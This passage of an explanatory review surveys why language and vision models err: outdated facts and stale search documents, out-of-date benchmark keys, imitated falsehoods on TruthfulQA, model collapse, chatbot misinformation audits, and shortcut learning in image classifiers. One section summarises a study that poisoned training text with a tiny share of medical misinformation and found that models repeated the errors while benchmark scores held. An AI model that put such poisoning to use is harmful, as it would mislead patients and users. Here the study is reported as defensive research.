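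Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, looked for cases in which a model has learned the new fact but still ranks the old one higher. They took 8,746 changes of office-holder between 2010 and 2024 from Wikidata and compared the probabilities that four open base models gave to the old and new names. The old name scored higher in 53 to 54% of cases, which is close to chance. The models had probably learned too little about many of these offices to have a sound basis for favouring either name.

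The researchers then kept only the cases in which the model gave the new name a reasonable probability once the question included a date. Of these, 4 to 10% met their strict definition of a conflict, in which the model preferred the old name by default and the new one when given a date. Putting a date before the original question, in a slightly different form, led the model to give the new name in 61 to 81% of the conflicts. Hossain and colleagues suspect that the models prefer the old names because they appear more often in the training text, but they did not count how often each name appears. Such conflicts seem to be real but fairly uncommon, at least for office-holders and in these models, the largest of which has 8 billion parameters.

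### Stale answers and invented ones

A reader who sees a wrong name usually can't tell whether it is out of date or made up. In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) separated the two by comparing models' answers with dated records from Wikidata. They wrote 3,511 questions about 1,342 facts, each asking who was head of government, head coach, chair or owner in a particular year between 2010 and 2026. They tested six open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and training cutoffs between September 2022 and June 2024.

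They then sorted the answers into five main categories, according to whether the fact had changed since the model's cutoff and whom the model named. The examples here come from Llama 2, which has a cutoff of September 2022:

| Category | Changed since cutoff? | Model's answer | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable-correct | No | The right holder | Chair of the Bank of England in 2014: Carney (correct) |
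| Anachronism | No | A holder whose term ended before the cutoff | Owner of Dynabook in 2020: Toshiba (correct answer: Sharp) |
| Stale recall | Yes | A holder whose term ended before the cutoff | Coach of Paris Saint-Germain in 2026: Tuchel (correct answer: Luis Enrique) |
| Obsolete-current | Yes | The holder at the cutoff | Governor of Pennsylvania in 2024: Wolf (correct answer: Shapiro) |
| Confabulation | Yes | Nobody on record in that role | Coach of NK Lokomotiva in 2026: Bilić (correct answer: Jelavić) |

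The Pennsylvania answer is what we would expect from a September 2022 cutoff, because Wolf was still governor then. The cutoff alone doesn't explain the Paris answer, because Tuchel had already left the club and a model that was fully up to date at its cutoff would have given a different name.

Answers like the one about Paris were common. Across the six models, 454 answers about changed facts named someone who had left before the cutoff, and 396 named the holder at the cutoff, so more than half of these stale answers were already out of date when the training text ended. This may be because older pages outnumbered newer ones, or because the later holder appeared on too few pages for the model to learn the name.

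Confabulations were even more common, with another 2,139 answers about changed facts matching nobody on record. Some of these may be due to gaps in Wikidata or names the matching program failed to recognise. Even so, the models probably lacked the fact more often than they stored an old version of it. They are small and old by current standards. A larger model would probably have learned more of the holders, so the proportions may be quite different in today's leading systems.

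### Detecting facts that have changed

Stale answers are hard to catch because models often give them with confidence. A common check measures entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many tokens and low when it strongly favours one. In tests by Elbadry and colleagues, an entropy filter missed 55% of the stale-recall answers, and 31% of those answers had lower entropy than the median correct answer. Asking the question several times can expose a guess, as when DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday, but it doesn't help much with stale answers because the model tends to repeat the same outdated name.

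Elbadry and colleagues therefore looked for a signal inside the models. As a model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple program that computes a weighted sum of these numbers, to distinguish changed facts from unchanged ones. They trained it on 80% of the facts and tested it on the other 20%.

They measured the probe's success with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen changed fact a higher score than a randomly chosen unchanged one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1. For example, suppose two changed facts score 0.9 and 0.4, and two unchanged facts score 0.6 and 0.1. The changed fact scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of a changed and an unchanged fact, so the AUROC is 0.75.

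The probe scored 0.80 to 0.93, depending on the model. Methods that look for signs that an answer is incorrect, uncertain or inconsistent averaged 0.49 to 0.56, which is close to guessing. These methods were not designed to detect change, so the comparison mainly shows that such signs are a poor guide to whether a fact has changed. The test used only questions about years after each model's cutoff. When earlier years were included, the probe scored 0.94 to 0.98, probably because the year in the question partly indicated the answer.

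A second probe separated stale recall from confabulation, with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.99. The hidden states therefore contain information, not visible in the answer, about whether a wrong name is outdated or made up.

It may seem odd that a model's hidden states could reveal a change that happened after its training text ended. The probe is presumably picking up something that makes a change likely, such as how often a role changes hands. The researchers tested a formula that uses only this turnover and the time since the cutoff:

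$$s = 1 - e^{-\rho\,(t - \tau)}$$

Here ρ is the number of changes per year before the cutoff, t is the year in the question and τ is the cutoff. If a football club replaced its coach every two years, ρ is 0.5, so three years after the cutoff the formula gives a 78% chance that the coach has changed. On facts with at least one recorded change before the cutoff, the formula had an AUROC of 0.709, while the probe reached 0.905. Turnover probably accounts for part of the signal, but the hidden states seem to contain other information too, perhaps how long the last known holder had served.

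Elbadry and colleagues also compared pairs of models on facts that changed between the two cutoffs. The model with the earlier cutoff received the higher score in at least 97.5% of these comparisons, which they take as evidence that the signal reflects each model's knowledge. But each model had its own probe, trained on labels that depended on that model's cutoff, which weakens this evidence.

The probe could still help a system decide when to search. In a simulation where the system could check only 20% of its answers, the probe found 63% of the stale facts. The turnover formula found 49%, and random checks would find 20%.

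### Old pages in search results

Search is the usual remedy for outdated knowledge, but it can also lead a model to give an outdated answer that it would not have given without searching. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) studied this in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, using 317 cases in which official advice or rules had reversed: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in platform policy.

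They first asked each question without any document and kept only those the model answered correctly. They then added a short dated passage with the old recommendation, from a real official source, and counted how many answers became wrong. With a neutral heading and no other instructions, 30% of the correct medical answers from Llama 3.1 8B became wrong, as did 37% of those from Qwen2.5 7B. Both are small open models. The rates rose to 66% and 75% when they told the model to follow the document over its prior knowledge if the two conflicted.

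A model that obeys such an instruction is arguably doing what the user asked, so the lower rates are probably a better guide to ordinary use. With the instruction, the rates varied widely by subject:

| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 76% | 62% | 35% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 85% | 61% | 25% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 20% | 29% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91% | 35% | 17% | 41% |

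The larger models were not consistently better at resisting outdated documents. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered at least 92% of the questions correctly without a document, but an old document made 74 of its 83 correct medical answers wrong. When the researchers gave six open models up-to-date medical passages in the same format, none of their correct answers became wrong, so adding a document does not in itself cause these errors.

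Each passage carried a date, so the models had the information to tell that it was old. To test whether they used the date, Ahmed and colleagues took 50 of the reversals and showed models the same old passage in two prompts. One prompt gave a current date when the old advice was still valid, and the other gave a date after it had been replaced, so the correct answer changed from the old advice to the new. Qwen2.5 72B switched answers correctly in only 6 of the 50 cases and Llama 3.1 70B in 7. When the prompt also stated when the old advice stopped applying, they switched in 50 and 47 cases. Large models can apply a stated expiry date, but they rarely work out from a publication date alone that advice has expired.

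Most web pages don't state when their advice will expire, so a search tool has to rely on other clues. Ahmed and colleagues tried ranking documents partly by date, in sets of one current document and two old ones. Doing so reduced the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10 percentage points when the dates were accurate. The method helped little when dates were missing, and wrong dates could move an old document to the top.

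These rates do not measure how often people who use search get stale answers. In the main experiment, the model always received an old passage and nothing newer to compare it with, while a real search may return several pages, or none that are out of date.

### Benchmarks with old answers

Tests for factual errors can go out of date too. A benchmark is a set of questions with an answer key, and the key usually stays the same when the facts change. One widely used benchmark from 2023 gives China as the world's most populous country, so a model that correctly answers India is marked wrong.

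Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, compared the answer keys of five popular benchmarks with current information from the web, using only questions whose answers can change over time. They found that 24 to 64% of the keys' answers to these questions were outdated by July 2025. They then tested eight models on the same questions. In 32 of the 40 combinations of model and benchmark, more than 10% of the model's answers matched current information but were wrong according to the old key. The figures are approximate, because an automatic search supplied the current answers and a manual check found about 90% of them accurate.

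An old key can also hide stale answers, since a model that still names China gets full marks.

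## The case that the training text is false

The web also contains many claims that were never true, such as endorsements of useless home remedies, invented quotations and misstatements of the law. Pretraining teaches a model to match its training text, so a model that learns these claims well should repeat them.

People who believe that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis may warn others, while few people bother to write that nothing much happens. People also tend to repeat a misconception in much the same words, which can lead a model to state it even when most of the training sentences on the subject are true. Suppose 100 sentences in a training text begin "If you crack your knuckles a lot, you". Forty continue "may get arthritis", and the other 60 say something true, in twelve wordings that each start with a different word and appear five times. A model that matches this text gives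 the myth a probability of 40% and each true wording 5%. If it always picks the most likely next word, it will state the myth every time.

Pages that debunk a myth usually repeat it first, so the myth appears more often in the training text. A model can still learn from these pages that the myth is false, provided it connects the myth with the correction that follows.

### TruthfulQA and imitated falsehoods

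*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), the best-known test of this explanation, distinguishes two kinds of error. When asked for 1241 × 123, GPT-3 answered 14812, but the correct answer is 152,643. The training text is unlikely to favour 14812, so a model that learned the text better should make fewer mistakes like this. But if a false answer is common in the text, such a model should give it more often. Lin and colleagues call these answers "imitative falsehoods".

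They wrote 817 questions, on subjects including health, law and conspiracy theories, that some people would answer wrongly because of a misconception. An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "No comment" was truthful but not informative. The best model was the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and a prompt that encouraged truthful answers:

| | Best model | Human |
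|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 58% | 94% |
| Truthful and informative | 21% | 87% |
| False and informative | 42% | 6% |

Part of the gap comes from the test's design. The human figures come from one person, who answered 250 of the questions with internet access, while GPT-3 had to answer without it. Lin and colleagues had also tested their early questions on GPT-3 and discarded those it consistently got right. So the 58% is a poor estimate of how often GPT-3 was truthful on ordinary questions.

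Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones of the same family, and the largest model in one open family was 17% less truthful than a model one-sixtieth its size. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model generated only "You smash a mirror," while the largest generated the answer that you will have seven years of bad luck.

As the mirror example suggests, small models sometimes scored well by giving uninformative answers. But larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version of the test, which did not allow vague answers. No model did significantly better than random guessing on that version.

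Two tests by Lin and colleagues suggest that larger models did worse because of the misconceptions, not because the wording of the questions confused them. In the first, the researchers changed one to three words in each of a set of questions to turn them into ordinary trivia with the same form, and larger models did better than smaller ones. In the second, they reworded the original questions, which made little difference, and larger models still did worse. The researchers did not count how often each misconception appeared in the training text.

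Some of the errors seem to come more from imitating fiction than from copying false beliefs on the web. When asked for a reasonable defence against a suspected vampire "in real life", GPT-3 recommended inviting the vampire in and driving a stake through it. Most text about vampires is fiction, so a model can produce a falsehood by imitating text that nobody meant as fact.

Other evidence also suggests that models reflect the views of whoever writes most of their training text. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a study in which models gave more positive answers about China's government and leaders in Chinese than in English. The study found a similar pattern for other countries with little media freedom, and the researchers think government control of the media is the reason. The same process could spread false claims, though a favourable answer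 is not necessarily false.

### What post-training has changed

Post-training makes a model's answers depend less on how common a claim is in the training text, because developers can reward a true answer even when that text favours a myth. Lin and colleagues expected post-training to improve truthfulness more than making models larger would. They later added results for several newer models, including InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained further on human ratings, and WebGPT, a version trained to search the web. The newer models did better, but the best was still far behind the human.

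Changing the prompt had a more limited effect. It changed how often GPT-3 was truthful, but not how often it was both truthful and informative. A prompt that encourages truthfulness seems to have produced more non-committal answers without adding knowledge.

TruthfulQA is now a poor test of the leading models. Its questions and answers have been public since 2021, so a current model may have learned them in training, and we could not infer from a high score how it handles other misconceptions.

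Tests built on new false claims avoid this problem. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested the six most widely used chatbots in the United States. They wrote 30 questions about 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran, or by groups aligned with them. Half the questions assumed the story was true. One asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, and every chatbot rejected the premise. Overall, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time.

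That is much better than we would expect from a program that just repeated common claims. Post-training doesn't explain all of the difference, though, because the chatbots could search the web and find articles that corrected the stories.

### Small amounts of medical misinformation

Models can learn errors from a small amount of false text. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data poisoning*, Alber and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001% of the tokens in the Pile, a public text collection, with medical misinformation. That is one token in 100,000. Models trained on the altered text were more likely to repeat medical errors.

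The altered models still did well on common benchmarks. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* concludes that benchmark scores cannot be the main evidence that a medical model is safe, and recommends testing models directly against misinformation. A benchmark that covers all of medicine probably contains few questions on any one subject, so a model could learn several dangerous falsehoods without its score falling much.

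False text that makes up a tiny share of the training data can still matter, because it may be a large share of the text on one subject. If a collection of a million pages includes 20 that describe a rarely used drug's side effects correctly and ten that describe them falsely, the false pages are only 0.001% of the collection but a third of the pages on those side effects. Ten false pages would make little difference on a subject that thousands of pages cover correctly.

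In a training text the size of Olmo 3's, which has 5.9 trillion tokens, even 0.001% would be 59 million tokens, enough to fill several hundred books. Because Alber and colleagues added the misinformation themselves, their experiment shows that false text can cause medical errors, but it doesn't measure how many of today's errors false text causes.

### Filtering the training text

One remedy is to remove false pages before training. Developers filter their text, and Meta told NPR that its protections start with "filtering the data the model learns from", but filtering for quality is not the same as checking facts. A filter can detect spam and garbled text fairly easily, while a false health article may be well written and appear on a respectable-looking site. GPT-3 learned partly from a filtered version of Common Crawl and still repeated many misconceptions.

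A cruder filter could delete every page that mentions a known myth, but it would also delete the pages that correct it, which could make models less accurate. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Wack and other researchers have found that including fact-checking articles in the training text can greatly improve models' answers. Adding reliable pages on neglected subjects may therefore help more than trying to find every unreliable one.

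### Text written by other models

Language models now write some of the text that later models learn from. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) studies the effect of repeating this over several generations. It describes "model collapse", a process in which models trained on their predecessors' output gradually lose information about the original text, starting with whatever was rare.

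Rare facts would disappear even if every model learned its training text perfectly. Suppose a fact makes up a share q of the statements that a model produces, and the next model trains on M of those statements, drawn at random. The chance that the fact is not among them is

$$(1 - q)^M \approx e^{-qM}$$

If M is 10,000 and the fact makes up one statement in 10,000, this chance is about 37%. For a fact ten times as common, it is less than one in 20,000. Once a fact drops out, it can't come back, because no later model in the chain sees it. A fact that survives may still become rarer by chance and drop out later.

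Shumailov and colleagues tested the idea on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on text from Wikipedia, which lowered its perplexity on similar text from 115 to 34. They then had it write a dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. The later models retained some of what the first had learned but predicted real text less well.

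After a passage about medieval church building, the second model in the chain mentioned a St Peter's Basilica in Buenos Aires, and a later one wrote about translation into more than 100 languages. But the first model, which had learned only from real text, had already misdated an 18th-century church to the late 19th century, so some of the errors came from using a very small model rather than from collapse.

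The usual reply is that developers don't have to train only on machine-written text. When Shumailov and colleagues included a random 10% of the original text in each generation, performance fell only slightly. But *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* describes collapse as highly sensitive to even very small amounts of machine-written text.

The 10% result is good evidence that some human text prevents the worst damage. It is weaker evidence about rare facts, because perplexity is averaged over all the text, so a model could lose many rare facts without its perplexity changing much. A fact stated on only one original page would also have just a 10% chance of being in the human text given to each generation. Developers can keep far more than 10%, since old collections of human writing still exist, but text from before ChatGPT's release in 2022 can't supply facts that have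 changed since.

### False claims in current chatbots

Tests by Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, show that false claims still reach chatbot users. In a trial published in August, it asked ChatGPT, Grok and several versions of Gemini about false claims and fake content circulating online, before and after publishing its articles about them. It found 39 major errors.

False training text can explain few of these errors. Many concerned pictures and videos. ChatGPT, Grok and two versions of Gemini mistook an AI-generated image of the Earth, supposedly taken on the Artemis II Moon mission, for a real one. Other errors concerned events too recent to be in the training text. Gemini 2.5 Flash misidentified a video as showing a march in May 2026, but Google released that model in 2025, so its training text could not have described the march. Grok also denied that Zohran Mamdani was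 mayor of New York. He became mayor in January 2026, so the answer seems more likely to have been outdated than learned from false text.

Gemini's answer in one case linked to fake news articles, so at least one error came from live search. Search may also explain why some errors disappeared after Full Fact published its articles, since a chatbot can find a new article long before its developer trains another model. Other errors remained. For example, Grok continued to describe a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant as real.

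Chatbots did better on more established subjects. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Its fact-checkers marked the answers to 22 of the questions, including some on voter ID and support for asylum seekers. No chatbot repeated the central false claim behind any of the sensitive civic questions. Typical mistakes were presenting old information as current and applying a rule from one part of the United Kingdom to all of it. The August claims were mostly new, and Full Fact had picked them because they were false or misleading, which probably explains much of the difference.

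NewsGuard's audits also suggest that search has a large effect on how often chatbots repeat false news. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reported that chatbots repeated false claims twice as often as a year earlier. Over the same period, companies had given their chatbots access to the web and made them decline fewer questions. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims in January 2026 and found that the chatbots repeated the claims more than 28% of the time. In the NPR test, Anthropic's Claude cited state-aligned sources more often in answers that failed to debunk a false story than in those that succeeded.

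False stories that chatbots find by searching today could end up in the training text of later models. Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026) reports that AI-generated false content makes up nearly a quarter of everything the charity checks. Full Fact chooses which claims to check, so the share across the whole web is probably much smaller.

### Errors without false text

The main objection to this explanation is that removing every false statement from the training text would not end factual errors. Kalai and Vempala's bound holds even when every training document is true. A model can also learn a misleading cue, such as a city's size, from correct sentences.

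Models can therefore make factual errors without training on false text, but false text is still a good explanation for some errors. It is most convincing when a model keeps giving the same wrong answer and that answer is a common online claim that was never true. Many of GPT-3's answers on TruthfulQA fit this description. False text is a less convincing explanation for the three different birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave for Kalai, and cleaner text would not have helped unless it also contained the right date.

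## How image classifiers learn misleading cues

Studies of image classifiers, which give pictures labels such as "cow" or "pneumonia", were the first to show clearly how models learn misleading cues. Cues are easier to study in pictures than in text because a researcher can cut out an animal, paste it onto another background and see whether the label changes.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions, such as real use. Animals learn shortcuts too. A colleague told Geirhos's team about rats that found their way through a maze by smelling the paint on its walls. The rats had seemed to be using slight differences in the walls' colour, although rats see colour poorly.

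### Cows, wolves and tanks

In the usual example of a shortcut, a classifier can often label cows correctly by responding to grass, because most photographs of cows also show it. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) tested a commercial service on three photographs of cows. It labelled a cow in an Alpine pasture "cow" with 99% confidence. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included "water" and "beach" but no animal, and for another by the sea, the closest label was "mammal". Geirhos and colleagues mention that a classifier may also make the opposite error and label empty green hills as a herd of grazing sheep.

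Three photographs are weak evidence, so the main experiment used camera traps, fixed cameras triggered by movement or heat. Each camera photographs every animal against nearly the same background. Beery and colleagues used 57,868 images from 20 places in the American Southwest. They trained a classifier on ten of the places, then tested it on images from other days at those ten and on images from nine new ones. It mislabelled 19% of the animals at the familiar places and 41% at the new ones, although the mix of species was similar overall.

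When the researchers trained and tested on images cropped to a box around the animal, the error rates fell substantially, to 8% at familiar places and 20% at new ones, but the rate at new places was still more than twice as high. Cropping removed most of the background but not all of it, and the cameras also differed in lighting and angle, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the background.

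Another famous classifier distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the photograph. Ribeiro and colleagues (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, made it bad on purpose to see whether people would notice, though people sometimes describe the flaw as an accident. They picked 20 training photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier labelled the animal a wolf if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and a husky otherwise, whatever the animal looked like.

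The researchers then showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight predictions were correct, and the two mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. Ten students said they would trust the classifier in the real world, and only 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After the students saw which parts of each photograph had most influenced the label, three trusted the classifier and 25 mentioned snow. This is good evidence that trained people can overlook a shortcut, but it doesn't show how often classifiers learn one by accident.

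According to an older, unverified story, the US Army trained a neural network to find tanks in photographs, then discovered that it had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay on the website gwern.net, collects many contradictory versions. In some the network learned the weather, and in others it learned the angle of the shadows or a difference in how the film was developed. Years of searching turned up no original report. The essay suggests that the story probably grew out of a question the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s.

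### Swapping the background

Better evidence comes from experiments that keep the object and change the background. In *Noise or Signal* (2020), Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues took some photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection used to train and compare classifiers, and sorted them into nine broad classes, such as dogs, insects and vehicles. They then cut out the objects and pasted them onto backgrounds from other photographs, either of the same class or of a random class. Both versions involve cutting and pasting, so the difference in accuracy between them measures the effect of a misleading background.

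Classifiers trained on all of ImageNet were 6 to 14 percentage points less accurate on images with random backgrounds, and those trained only on the nine classes were 13 to 22 points less accurate. Classifiers trained on backgrounds alone, with the objects removed, labelled about 40 to 50% of test images correctly, compared with 11% for guessing.

For 87.5% of the objects, the team found at least one background that made a classifier predict the background's class instead of the object's. This figure reflects the worst of many backgrounds for each object, so it is a poor estimate of how often the error occurs in ordinary photographs.

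Backgrounds also help classifiers recognize objects, and about 35% of the test images were classified correctly only with their own background. People use context too, since a blurry shape on a branch is probably a bird. The more accurate classifiers in the study tended to get more information from backgrounds, but swapping the background affected them less.

### Pneumonia and the hospital

Classifiers can learn cues that a person would never think to check. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a classifier on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Its AUROC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two institutions and 0.815 on X-rays from a hospital network in Indiana. Guessing would give 0.5.

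The likely reason is that 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed signs of pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of those from NIH. A program that ignored the lungs and ranked every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one would reach 0.861. A separate classifier could identify the hospital in more than 99.9% of the images from both places. Technicians put a small metal token in the corner of the image, which made this easy, but most other parts of the image also revealed the hospital.

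The pneumonia classifier's scores fit this explanation. Its AUROC was 0.931 on the two hospitals together. On each hospital alone, where identifying the hospital doesn't help, it was only 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for NIH.

Zech and colleagues then tested the cause directly. They made new datasets with 10,000 patients from each hospital and chose how common pneumonia was in each:

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUROC at the same hospitals | AUROC in Indiana |
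|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the hospital became a better predictor of pneumonia, the classifiers scored higher on new X-rays from the same hospitals and lower on those from Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because that set contained only 39 cases of pneumonia. Still, the gap between the two scores is large in the last two rows and nearly absent in the first, which is strong evidence that the classifiers were using the hospital as a cue.

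### Why training favours such cues

A simple example shows why training can favour the background over the object. Suppose we have 1,000 photographs of waterbirds and 1,000 of landbirds. 95% of the waterbirds are over water, and 95% of the landbirds are over land. One rule looks only at the background, and another looks only at the bird's shape and is right 90% of the time on any background:

| Rule | All 2,000 birds | 1,900 typical birds | 100 exceptions |
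|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | 95% | 100% | 0% |
| Shape only | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Training that rewards average accuracy favours the background rule, even though it is wrong about every duck on a lawn.

Using both cues would not necessarily help. If the shape rule's mistakes are unrelated to the background, the two rules disagree on about 280 photographs. The background is right in the 190 that show typical birds, and the shape is right in the 90 that show exceptions. A classifier that can't tell these cases apart therefore gets the highest average accuracy by always following the background, even though it then gets all 100 exceptions wrong.

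If the shape rule were right 99% of the time, the rules would disagree on about 118 photographs, and the shape rule would be right on 99 of them. This may partly explain why changing the background had less effect on the more accurate classifiers in the ImageNet experiment.

Some cues are also easier to learn than others. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small neural network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could have told them apart by shape, number of white pixels or location, and it learned to use location. When the researchers moved the stars and moons, it did no better than guessing. Since location worked as well as shape on the training pictures, they gave no indication that the network was meant to use shape.

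Common training methods tend to find simple rules first. Once a simple rule has made the loss small, a more complicated rule can reduce it only slightly. More data from the same source doesn't help, as with capitals and large cities.

The usual test doesn't reveal the problem either. Developers typically split a collection at random, train on one part and test on the other, so a link between cows and grass appears in both parts. This is how a shortcut differs from textbook overfitting:

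| What the model has learned | Training images | New images from the same source | Images from a different source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details of particular training images (overfitting) | Does well | Does badly | Does badly |
| A shortcut | Does well | Does well | Does badly |
| The intended rule | Does well | Does well | Does well |

The pneumonia classifier belongs in the second row. Zech and colleagues stopped training it when its accuracy on separate images from the same hospitals stopped improving. This is a standard protection against overfitting, but the classifier still did worse on images from Indiana.

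The worse of two classifiers can even score higher when the test data comes from the same source as the training data. Ribeiro and colleagues compared two classifiers that sorted online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. They had removed many cues such as the posters' names from one classifier's training data. The classifier trained with those cues scored higher on posts from the same collection (94.0% against 88.6%) but lower on new websites (57.3% against 69.0%).

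### Balanced data and worst-group training

If training neglects exceptions because they are rare, one remedy is to give them more weight. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) tested this on Waterbirds, a dataset they built by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto pictures of water or land. They put 95% of waterbirds on water and 95% of landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed waterbirds on land.

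The two kinds of bird and two kinds of background make four groups. The researchers measured accuracy in each group and reported the lowest, known as worst-group accuracy. In the example with 2,000 birds, worst-group accuracy is 0% for the background rule and 90% for the shape rule.

They compared standard training with two alternatives. One was to draw training images from the four groups equally often. The other, called group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), tries to make the loss of the worst-served group as small as possible:

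$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim P_g}\left[\ell(\theta; (x,y))\right]$$

Here θ stands for the weights, g for one of the four groups, P_g for the images in that group, and ℓ for the loss on an image x with the correct label y. During training, the method keeps increasing the weight of whichever groups have the highest loss. Both alternatives greatly improved accuracy on the worst group:

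| Training method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.0% | 63.7% |
| Equal sampling of groups | 95.1% | 88.0% |
| Group DRO | 93.5% | 91.4% |

The average fell partly because of how the researchers calculated it. They weighted each group by its share of the training data, where exceptions are rare, so classifying the exceptions correctly raises the average only a little.

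Group DRO worked much less well with ordinary training settings, reaching only 76.9% accuracy on the worst group. Networks of this size can memorise their training images, and with these settings both standard training and group DRO labelled every training image correctly. The loss was then close to zero in every group, which left group DRO almost nothing to improve. Penalising large weights or stopping training early improved its results by keeping the network from fitting the training images so closely. Shortcuts and overfitting can therefore occur together. The network probably learned to use the background for most birds and memorised many of the exceptions, which did not help it classify new ones.

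Balancing the data helped in other experiments too. Xiao and colleagues trained a classifier on objects with random backgrounds, which made it 17.3 percentage points more accurate on test images of the same kind but less accurate on unaltered photographs. Zech and colleagues' classifier did better in Indiana when pneumonia was equally common at both training hospitals. On new X-rays from those two hospitals, however, it had the lowest AUROC in the experiment, so a developer who checked only those X-rays would have rejected it.

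The main difficulty is that someone first has to know what the cue is. Sagawa and colleagues knew the background of every bird because they had chosen it, but Zech and colleagues learned only afterwards, by looking through the images, that one Mount Sinai department stored its X-rays with light and dark reversed.

Knowing the groups may not be enough if the birds within a group change. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species among the exceptions in Waterbirds, and most of the existing methods it tested became notably less accurate on the worst group. It also notes that the dataset labels three species of landbird as waterbirds, so some answers counted as errors in earlier results were correct.

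### Context in current models

Most of these classifiers are small and old by current standards, but newer ones still depend on backgrounds. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) tested 35 models on ImageNet objects pasted into scenes from which the original object had been removed. They ranked the pairings by how similar the new object's class was to the original's. Accuracy fell for all 35 models as the classes became less similar, by about 9 to 19 percentage points from the most to the least similar pairs. The models included CLIP, which learned from images and their captions, so training on language does not remove the effect.

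The drop depends on how one measures similarity between classes. Bersch and colleagues used the classifiers' own weights, and measures based on word meanings gave a different pattern. Nature backgrounds mostly made unrelated objects harder to recognise, while some backgrounds with buildings or other signs of people made them easier to recognise.

Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, make similar mistakes. *ORIC* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples from GPT-5. The model missed a large train in a picture of an office, and it falsely reported a ball in a picture of a baseball field, where a ball would be plausible.

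In a small experiment, Li and colleagues kept 50 pictures the same and changed the object in each question. For example, they asked whether a baseball field contained a vehicle instead of a bat. GPT-5's F1 score, which combines how many of its answers are right with how many of the true cases it finds, fell from 100 to about 61. Guessing would score about 50. Three open models' scores fell by similar amounts. Some of the new objects may have been harder to see, so context may not explain the whole drop. On the full test of 2,000 questions, GPT-5 scored 78.6.

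Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, collected 124 misleading cues from GPT-4o's mistakes. In one case, an open umbrella led the model to say the weather was rainy when the sun was shining. The researchers then tested 15 models on artificial images containing these cues. OpenAI's o3 answered 50% of the questions correctly, compared with 85% on ordinary images. Guessing would have scored 41%. We should expect a smaller drop in normal use, because the researchers kept only cues that had lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by at least 30 percentage points.

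Warning GPT-4o about misleading cues raised its accuracy on these images from 43% to 58%. Training Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, on artificial images with some of the cues had a larger effect, raising its accuracy on real images with other cues from 35% to 78%. But the training also lowered its general performance by 14%. Yang and colleagues think the model had been relying on such cues to answer ordinary questions, where they usually help.

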